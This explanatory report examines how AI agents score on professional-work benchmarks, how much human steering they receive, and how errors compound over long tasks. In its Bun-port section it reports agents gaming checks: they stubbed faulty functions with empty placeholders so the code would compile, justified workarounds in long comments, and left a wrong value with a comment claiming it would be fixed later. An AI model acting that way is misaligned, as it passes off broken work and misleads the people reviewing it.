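Newer benchmarks use larger jobs that resemble what people are paid to do. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects work that professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks, in 55 fields. One task is to move a running cheetah into a video of another race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. The agent gets a virtual computer with the necessary software and up to five hours. Programs then check the files it produces, usually against an expert's version or a fixed list of requirements.

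In June 2026 the best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, fully completed 24% of the public tasks, including 38% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported this result in July, but by then GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 30.6%, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, leads the archived leaderboard for the original tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, with 38.2%.

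A revised set of 122 tasks has since replaced the original. On 23 November, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 45.9% of tasks fully completed. Part of the latest rise comes from the revision, since Opus 5.5 scored five points higher on the new set than on the old one, and Astra scored eight points higher. But the increase from 24% to 38% took only a few months on nearly the same tasks, which supports the view that better models and harnesses reduce the need for help.

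The failures also suggest where the agent needed help. Sun and colleagues classified the failed runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and attributed about three quarters to misunderstanding the job or choosing the wrong approach. The agent often wrote a quick script when a professional would have used specialised software. The researchers conclude that it lacked knowledge of the field more than the ability to carry out a plan.

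Agents did much worse on office projects with scattered information. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks in four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks. Specialists from companies such as Google and McKinsey helped build them. To write a board presentation, for example, an agent may have to search hundreds of files, including emails and chat messages that contradict each other. In June the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%. Stronger models usually delivered something usable but missed requirements, some of which appeared only in the source files.

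Newer models have overtaken Fable 5 on this test. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with an Elo rating of 1811. This rating combines the share of criteria met with head-to-head comparisons of quality. It measures how well a model does relative to its competitors, but not how many tasks it completes without a fault, so there is no direct update to the 3% figure.

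The Remote Labor Index, from the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests agents on paid projects from freelance platforms, in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that the agent Manus led at the launch in October 2025, completing 2.5% of projects acceptably. By mid-2026, before OpenAI released Astra and Anthropic released Opus 5.5, the best agents were still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*.

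OpenAI's own evaluation of everyday tasks produced far more favourable results. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that the company surveyed about 4,000 people on what they would like an assistant to do. About 100 users then wrote tasks, described the personal context they would give the model, and drew up the grading criteria. They had to show that they could recognise a right answer. Someone who proposed a financial-planning task, for instance, needed several years' experience of working with a financial adviser. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, released nine months earlier.

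### Why the scores lie so far apart

These benchmarks tested different models in different months, but results vary widely even for the same model. Astra's scores on several of them range from below 5% to 80%. The table also includes two specialised tests: MBABench 2.0, on which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, and a set of 50 professional tax assignments from Surge AI's *DAYJOB*.

| Test | What the figure counts | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
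|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's everyday tasks | Score on users' criteria | 80% | HeadTopics |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Average score, with partial credit | 73.1% | Snorkel AI |
| ShellBench | Attempts that meet every criterion | 62.5% | Koc and colleagues |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Tasks fully completed | 42.6% | Snorkel AI |
| MBABench 2.0 | Tasks passed, in the Codex harness | 15.8% | Snorkel AI |
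| DAYJOB: Tax | Attempts that reach 95% of the criteria | 4.8% | Surge AI |

On Agents' Last Exam, partial credit alone raises the score by 30 points for the same work. If a job has ten independent criteria and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 35% of the time. With thirty criteria, it meets them all only 4% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, the stronger models met between 40% and 55% of individual criteria, depending on how many files they had to consult, so unsurprisingly they almost never met all of them. OpenAI's figure probably includes partial credit too, because HeadTopics reports a score of 93.1% for a single task, finding a kindergarten after a move, and one pass-or-fail attempt could not produce that score.

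All-or-nothing grading can be too harsh. One ShellBench task is to find a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, when an old listing and a recent email conflict about whether one place is open. Across all models, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because the answer did not name its supporting files, which the user had asked for. Koc and colleagues point out that these attempts received the same grade as a recommendation for a closed restaurant.

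Some work can be worthless if one part is wrong, so partial credit would overstate how well the agent did. Agents' Last Exam therefore often sets a minimum condition. If an agent writes instructions for a cutting machine that would make the tool collide with something, the task scores zero, however precise the rest is. ShellBench treats some safety failures the same way. An agent that picks the right clinic appointment but reveals a private calendar entry in its reply fails the task.

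Standards also differ because work can meet its specification and still be unacceptable to the recipient. Code can pass every test but duplicate existing functions or ignore a project's conventions, and the project's maintainers may then refuse to merge it (add it to their software). FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis also runs, sets agents 132 tasks in real open-source projects and grades their code on whether a maintainer would merge it. The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance work, which helps explain its low scores.

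The harness matters less than the model on average, but it can change an individual result considerably. ShellBench's five harnesses had nearly identical averages, between 42.9% and 45.2%. Yet GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in one of them, Hermes, and 53.2% in Claude Code. On the restaurant task, failing to name its sources was the only reason Sol failed in eight of nine attempts in Codex, but in one of nine in a harness called OpenClaw. On MBABench, Snorkel AI lists Astra at 15.8% in Codex and half that in ChatGPT. A user who finds an agent inadequate in one product may be seeing the effects of the product as much as the model.

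Reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it acts, has a comparable effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads AA-Briefcase at its maximum effort setting but comes ninth on ShellBench, which averages scores over three effort settings. Sonnet's ShellBench pass rate rises from 29.8% at the lowest of the three to 48.9% at the highest.

Ambiguous or faulty tasks lower scores without revealing much about an agent's ability. Of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, 24 had errors such as wrong answer keys or unclear instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues excluded these, accuracy improved significantly for every agent. On ShellBench, it is harder to tell a faulty task from a demanding one. One of its tasks requires a plan that keeps a child's school pickup covered. Not mentioning the pickup counts as a failure, and 422 of 531 submissions failed this criterion. A thoughtful human assistant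 might have raised it. AA-Briefcase deliberately makes agents find requirements that are not in the instruction, whereas OpenAI's users supplied personal context with their tasks.

The people who build a test also influence its results. OpenAI designed its everyday evaluation, ran it on its own models and announced the scores. ShellBench's lead author works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, which came first among the harnesses by a hundredth of a percentage point. When the researchers rescored the work without the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex moved from fourth to first. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested, though human graders agreed with about 90% of its verdicts on a sample of individual criteria.

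Benchmark builders also select for difficulty, because a test that every leading model passes can't rank them. The hardest group in Agents' Last Exam contains tasks that almost every agent fails, so adding or removing some of them would change the headline figure even if the agents stayed the same. A 40% pass rate on such a collection does not mean an agent could do 40% of a professional's work. ShellBench is closer to a sample of what people request, since its tasks come from the most common groups of requests in its data, but its reviewers also considered difficulty when choosing which tasks to keep.

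## How much human steering agents receive in practice

Benchmark designers leave an agent alone until it has finished, then grade the result. In ordinary use, a person is often watching and may rescue a job that was heading for failure or interrupt one that was going well. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell agents and use them in their own research, each published figures in 2026 on how often people step in.

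### What an intervention rate counts

Suppose the owner of the web shop gives her agent ten jobs and intervenes six times, always on the same job. She has intervened in 10% of jobs, and an average of 0.6 times per job. If the agent started and stopped work 120 times over the ten jobs, she has intervened in 5% of its turns. All three figures are intervention rates. If she had spread the six interventions over six different jobs, the first rate would be 60% and the other two would be the same.

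The measured amount of steering also depends on which jobs are counted. Counting only the jobs that ended well leaves out any that the user corrected several times and then abandoned. The result also depends on which messages are classified as corrections, and OpenAI and Anthropic use language models to classify them. Anthropic says its staff cannot check most of the results by hand because privacy rules keep them from reading users' sessions.

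### OpenAI's research staff

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published a post describing how its research organisation uses programming agents. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths between January and July, but OpenAI concludes that agents "still require significant human steering to be successful", especially on complex tasks.

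For these figures, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Its chart of success rates also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably the easiest to check, such as fixing a program that crashes. Vaguer work, where people may steer more, is more likely to have been excluded. OpenAI's post does not define "intervention", so it is unclear whether answering an agent's question counts.

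If more than half of the successes involved human help, an agent that succeeded on 70% of such tasks would have finished fewer than 35% of them unaided. Ramez Naam read the September chart as showing no rise in unaided success, which would mean that the overall rise came from tasks on which people were helping. OpenAI's later estimates are hard to reconcile with that reading, since they show unaided success on tasks of this length more than doubling between March and October. Both could be right if most of the increase came after July.

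Press accounts slightly overstated the finding. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security) and *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) both say that more than half of these tasks "required" an intervention, but OpenAI's data show only that they involved one. A researcher may redirect an agent from a slow method to save twenty minutes, even though the agent would eventually have finished the task without help.

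The count also leaves out a lot of human steering. OpenAI announced in the same post that it now has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Someone still has to define those tasks, and people at OpenAI set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text its agents produce. Writing a precise brief is also a way of steering the work, and it may leave the researcher with no need to intervene later.

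Researchers also have less attention to give each agent than they used to. By mid-August the organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Jungco points out that this is 24.8 hours of total running time across agents working in parallel, and does not mean that research output tripled. Someone with four agents running at once can't follow each of them closely. Interventions per task could therefore fall even if the agents had not improved.

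### Anthropic's users and staff

Anthropic's study of Claude Code, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, instead timed each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January. That threshold then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

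Turn length is a poor guide to ability, because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn. Anthropic found that the longest turns grew steadily and did not jump when it released a new model. It takes this as a sign that other things had changed besides the model. Experienced users may have come to trust the tool, people may have set it larger tasks, and the product improved.

The records also show that supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A beginner who approves each action beforehand has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and stops it when something looks wrong.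 Experienced users may also attempt harder work.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and sees the pattern as evidence that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. These stops make any count of interventions harder to interpret. If the owner of the web shop answers "store credit" when the agent asks about refunds, her reply counts as an intervention, even though a careful employee would have asked too. The count would be lower if the agent had guessed wrong without asking.

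The figures that look most like progress come from Anthropic employees' own use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, its success rate on their hardest category of tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged both how difficult the sessions were and whether they succeeded. The two changes together are better evidence than either alone, because they make it less likely that people had stopped paying attention.

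In September 2026 Anthropic published another measure, its R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out and how independently. Claude "leads" 26% of this work, according to the ratings for August, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, which Anthropic labels AL4, people supervise the work and may still correct it, so 26% is not the share that Claude completes alone. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overestimate Claude's contribution, the index will be too high. The index can also rise because the mix of work changes. If a research team runs many more routine experiments because agents are cheap, the agents' share goes up even if the staff still do everything they did before.

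### A software port and two research papers

In May 2026, one engineer supervised agents that translated a large program into another programming language, and the translation is now widely used. A few months later, researchers reported that agents given two open research questions, and far less human steering, had produced papers that experts rejected outright.

The program is Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), written by Bun's creator, describes the project in detail. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so he is not a neutral witness. Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. They sometimes forgot to, or released it twice, which made Bun leak memory or crash. Rust, the new language, prevents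 many of these mistakes automatically.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and had it write a guide from the conclusions. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code, at least two others looked for mistakes in it, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once. The first full draft did not run, and one stage of the repairs began with about 16,000 errors from the compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Eleven days after the start, the Rust version passed Bun's entire test suite on six platforms, and Sumner merged it.

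He spent most of those eleven days reading the agents' output and having Claude change their instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the full run, several copies of Claude were undoing one another's work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year, and that the agents' work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his own copy of Claude Code, confirming that it now contains the Rust version.

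Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two papers that were not yet public. One concerned the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have shifted away from the kind a prediction model was built for. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 in model credits, rented processors and web access. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as if they were submissions to a leading conference. They gave one a 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject").

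The researchers deliberately gave no advice about either question. They intervened three times during the runs, to repair a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite. The agents handled the rest of the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and fixed four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

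The agents lacked judgment about the research. The agent working on personas planned to spend 42 hours exploring different methods but settled on the first one after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked data sets, and never started afresh. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. The original authors found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and were interested in a few minor results, but neither agent made real progress on its question.

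| | Bun port | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Model and harness | Early Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw |
| Starting point | A complete working program | An open question |
| Checks available to the agents | Compiler, test suite, AI reviewers | AI reviewers |
| Duration | 11 days | 6 days |
| Human input during the work | One engineer watching most of the time | Three interventions, none on the substance |
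| Model costs | About $165,000 | Under $1,500 per paper |
| Result | All tests passed, 19 known faults found later | Both rejected |

The most important difference is the test suite. Bun's tests contain more than a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they work whether Bun is in Zig or Rust. The old program's behaviour was the standard for correctness, and the tests recorded much of it, so the agents and Sumner could see what was still broken and whether each repair had worked. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

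The only feedback the research agents got was opinions. They could send drafts to outside AI reviewing tools and to a separate copy of the model, which saw only the paper itself. These reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that the data was hand-picked. But they listed the serious problems beside many small ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One agent went through ten rounds of review and revision and got a "Weak Reject" every time. An agent can see progress when fewer tests fail, but this one couldn't tell from the repeated verdict whether it was getting closer to acceptance. One outside tool was much more lenient, and both agents gave its favourable reviews too much weight. It's also uncertain how good the stricter reviewers were, because Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers deserved rejection,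 so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally accurate.

The port and the research differed in many other ways. Sumner had a newer model, a far larger budget and years of knowledge of the code. People also seldom publish accounts of failed ports. The research has weaknesses too, since the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the core researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, which they disclose. They repeated one of the two research projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and got similar failures, although this agent found a better data set and spent its whole budget in just over two days. None of these runs used the models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since September.

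The research runs allow a fairer comparison, because the same model in the same harness did both the engineering and the science. It succeeded at the engineering, where a crashed machine is obvious and a working one confirms the repair, but failed when it had to decide whether a result was convincing. Work on reproducing research fits this pattern. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of published results on CORE-Bench in 2024 to near the maximum score fifteen months later. In that test, the agent gets the paper's code and data, and the published results are a definite standard to check against.

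Even with tests, the port needed human steering. The compiler accepted empty placeholder functions, and Sumner saved time by noticing them early, though later tests would probably have exposed them. He also had to confirm that the agents were running the tests. A test suite takes over much of the checking that a person would otherwise do, but someone still had to choose the goal, decide to translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and keep 64 agents from getting in one another's way.

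### Why the rate misleads in both directions

The research agents worked for six days with three interventions and produced nothing that their graders would accept. Counting interventions alone would still make them look more autonomous than the agents that ported Bun. Sumner doesn't give a count for the million-line port, and it would be hard to make one. When he banned a version-control command, a single message changed the behaviour of all 64 agents, which could count as one intervention or as 64.

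An intervention rate can also stay the same while agents improve, because people give better agents harder work. The table below illustrates this with invented figures. The new agent needs help less often on both short and long jobs, so its users give it many more long ones.

| | Share of jobs, old agent | Jobs needing help | Share of jobs, new agent | Jobs needing help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour jobs | 80% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
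| Eight-hour jobs | 20% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| All jobs | 100% | 28% | 100% | 28% |

The bottom row shows no change because of a selection effect, in which the agent's own progress changes which tasks end up in the data. OpenAI has evidence of this shift, since its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes part of the problem. But four-to-eight-hour tasks may themselves have become harder or vaguer since January, in which case the agents have improved more than the chart suggests. The average rate can also fall without any improvement in the agent, for example if thousands of beginners start using it for simple jobs.

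People also intervene when the agent doesn't need it. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions, 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue by themselves, and another 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the result. Human involvement can even be higher on easy work. Among the actions that outside developers' agents take through Anthropic's models, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of those on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People supervise small jobs most closely because checking every action becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

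The opposite error is harder to see, because the data don't record interventions that should have happened but didn't. Someone who knew the field and was watching the personas agent could usefully have told it in the fifth hour to try its other two methods. People did watch the port of Bun, but some errors still got through. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, all of which his team has since fixed. In one of them, an agent had filled in a temporary value of 64 where the original program used 2,048 or more, with a comment saying that a later stage would supply the right value, but none did. As a result, Bun could keep track of only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects hit the limit. The reviewing agents, the tests and Sumner all missed the error, so no correction appears in the record of the port. Every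 such error that human reviewers miss makes an agent look more independent than it was.

The selection effect disappears only if different agents are given the same tasks. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage data the tasks keep changing, because users choose new ones every day. SWE-Together comes closer because it gives every agent the same tasks, and it found that stronger agents generally needed fewer corrections. But those corrections come from a simulated user, which may let more mistakes pass, or catch more of them, than the person whose sessions it replays.

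## How errors accumulate over a long task

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong than a short one. In the port of Bun, one leftover value among a million lines of code broke some users' projects. Researchers have proposed several formulas for how success declines as tasks get longer, and their predictions differ most for very short and very long tasks. The choice of formula therefore affects estimates of how soon people could leave an agent alone with work that has to be right almost every time.

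### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with independent probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chances then multiply, as they do for pass^k:

P(success) = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task (0.99^100). If its accuracy per step is p, its chance of completing n steps is p^n, which falls to 50% at n = ln 0.5 / ln p. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

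| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Length completed half the time | Length completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that, under this formula, small gains in already high per-step accuracy let an agent complete much longer tasks. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, which looks like stagnation, but the agent can then complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate. When p is close to 1, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length. METR's time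 horizon could therefore keep doubling while scores on short tests barely moved. The formula sets no maximum length as long as the error rate keeps falling.

### LeCun's argument and its premises

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to argue that language models have no future. One of his slides for a debate at New York University was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on those before it. LeCun let e stand for the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. He argued that training can make e smaller but cannot remove the problem, so solving it would require a different kind of model. According to PPC Land, a trade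 publication, he was still making the argument in September 2025.

The algebra behind the error-compounding argument is correct. Miranda (2026) explains in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the dispute is over the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that they cannot be repaired. With an error rate of 1% per token, the formula gives a model only an even chance of writing 69 correct tokens, or about two or three sentences. To get a 5,000-token program right nine times out of ten, a model would have to average no more than one fatal error in about 47,000 tokens.

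LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 1% of its steps on average, but they all occur in half of its tasks, where its error rate is 2%. It then completes 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if its errors were spread evenly. Real agents' failures do cluster on particular tasks, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ShellBench.

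Many errors are also harmless. The formula treats every departure from a correct answer as fatal, but there are usually many acceptable ways to write a program or an email. If the web-shop agent gives a variable a clumsy name, customers can still pay.

The assumption that errors are permanent is the least realistic one for an agent with tools. The web-shop agent went through sixty steps and a dozen failed tests before it delivered a working checkout. If each failed test had been a fatal error, its accuracy would have been 80% per step, and it would have had about one chance in 650,000 of finishing. It finished because each failed test led to a correction. A commenter on the online essay *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* makes a similar point about models that reason in writing. A model can write down a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall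 as the text gets longer.

Miranda proposes an alternative model in which an agent moves between two states, on track and off track. Suppose an agent that is on track has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and one that is off track has a 10% chance of getting back on. Over a long task, the chance that the agent is on track at any given step settles at about 91% (0.10 / 0.11), and it is about the same after 100 steps as after 1,000. Without recovery, the chance of still being on track would be 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000.

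But some mistakes are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of the shop's orders. If one error in ten is permanent, the chance of success after 1,000 steps falls to about 37%. The chance of success then declines exponentially again, but only the permanent errors determine the rate. Miranda suggests testing whether this model fits real systems better than LeCun's formula, but he reports no results.

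LeCun's supporters have a second version of the argument that does not assume errors are independent. A model that learns by imitating human writing has mostly seen text that makes sense. If it is analysing a chess game and wrongly writes that the queen has been captured, it has produced a kind of text that chess books rarely contain. It then continues as though the statement were true, and its next moves get worse. On this view, each error makes the next more likely, so long texts deteriorate even faster than the formula predicts. The commenter who made this argument in the same discussion thought the remedy would be to train on a vast collection of models' mistakes and their corrections, but he thought such a collection was unlikely ever to exist.

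The essay replies that a model may need to learn only how to correct small deviations before they grow. It also argues that a long text can be statistically very unlike anything a human would have written and still be sensible and true. Sinha and colleagues tested whether models actually get worse after their own mistakes.

### A half-life for agents

The formula counts steps, but METR measures tasks by how long they take a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, carried the idea over to METR's data by using the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. He proposed that an agent's hazard rate is the same for every minute of human work. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

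P(success) = 2^(−t / T)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to get through both days.

The model also determines how time horizons at different success rates relate to each other. For an 80% chance of success, t / T = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, the best model METR had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of 0.25 was close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. Across the models Ord looked at, his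 curve fitted about as well as METR's, although it uses one number per model instead of two.

Ord took the fit of a constant hazard rate to agents' results as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate would have given about 6%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but he also noted that the data combined people of different ability, and a mixed group can produce this pattern even if each member has a constant hazard rate.

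### A hazard rate that falls

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant hazard rate by fitting a Weibull curve, which researchers often use to model how long patients or machines survive. Written in terms of the 50% horizon T, it adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

P(success) = 2^(−(t / T)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises over time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so the longer something has lasted, the less likely it is to fail soon. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model he tested, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

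In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and gave up his hypothesis of a constant rate. He was convinced because every model had a k significantly below 1, and he describes the agents' values as clustered around 0.6. The better fit alone did not persuade him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The table shows what this changes for three workers who all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

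| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

An agent does better than Ord first predicted on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, but worse on shorter ones. The shorter tasks matter more to someone who wants to leave the agent unsupervised, because she would choose tasks well within its horizon. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/70. Assuming that horizons double every seven months, Ord had estimated that agents would complete tasks of any given length with 99% reliability about four years after doing so with 50% reliability. With the lower k, the same calculation gives almost six years, though both estimates would be shorter if horizons doubled faster.

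Better models have not had noticeably lower values of k, which sets the shape of the hazard curve. According to Hamilton, they have improved by lowering the hazard rate at every task length. After METR added new data, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same overall hazard level as people, but people still had a lower k. Hamilton warns that the data are limited and that k and the overall hazard level are hard to estimate separately.

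Hamilton interprets a falling hazard rate as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go, but a mix of easy and hard tasks would also produce a falling rate. METR's tests record whether an attempt passed, but not when a failed one went wrong, so the hazard rate has to be inferred by comparing tasks of different lengths. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. An agent then has a 27% chance of failing in the first hour. By the ninth hour, nearly all the attempts that haven't failed are on easy tasks, and the chance of failing in that hour is below 5%. The overall hazard rate has fallen sharply, even though the agent is no more reliable late in any given task than early on.

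Ord raised this possibility in his first paper. It fits GPT-5's record of always passing some tasks near its horizon and always failing others. Hamilton also notes that length and difficulty are too closely linked in METR's data to really tell apart. A k below 1 is therefore good evidence that Ord's formula predicts success poorly, but weak evidence about what happens during a run.

### What the measured ratios can show

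METR's corrected 80% horizons are between 10% and 25% as long as the 50% horizons, which fits the revised theory better than the original. The original theory, with its constant hazard rate, predicts 32%, while the revised theory, which uses a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, predicts 15%.

These ratios depend heavily on the curve METR fits. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard curve gives a ratio of 10%. Using the same slope for every model raises it to 19%, according to figures METR published in March. Keeping the standard curve but adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths gives about 17%. All three are below 32%, so the evidence against a constant hazard rate doesn't depend on one choice of curve.

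*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also explains that there is more than one way to define an 80% success horizon. One is the length of the longest task the agent can complete 80% of the time, if the task is of average difficulty for its length. Another is the length at which the agent completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks. The second horizon is shorter because some tasks are much harder than average, and these lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. The second is the relevant one for a shop owner who hands over whatever comes up that day.

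At higher levels of reliability, the choice of curve matters even more. The Weibull curve and METR's almost coincide between 20% and 80% success, but according to Ord, the Weibull horizon at 99% is only a twentieth as long as METR's. Hamilton found that each curve fitted seven models better, with a slight advantage for METR's overall. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons with any confidence.

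### How one mistake leads to another

To find out what happens during a run, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that only its length could make hard. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the knowledge (the list) and the plan (which word came next), so the model only had to carry out the steps.

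One study tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, first without letting them reason in writing. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 15. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models got much further than small ones, although the task required no extra knowledge. Their accuracy on individual turns still fell as the run went on.

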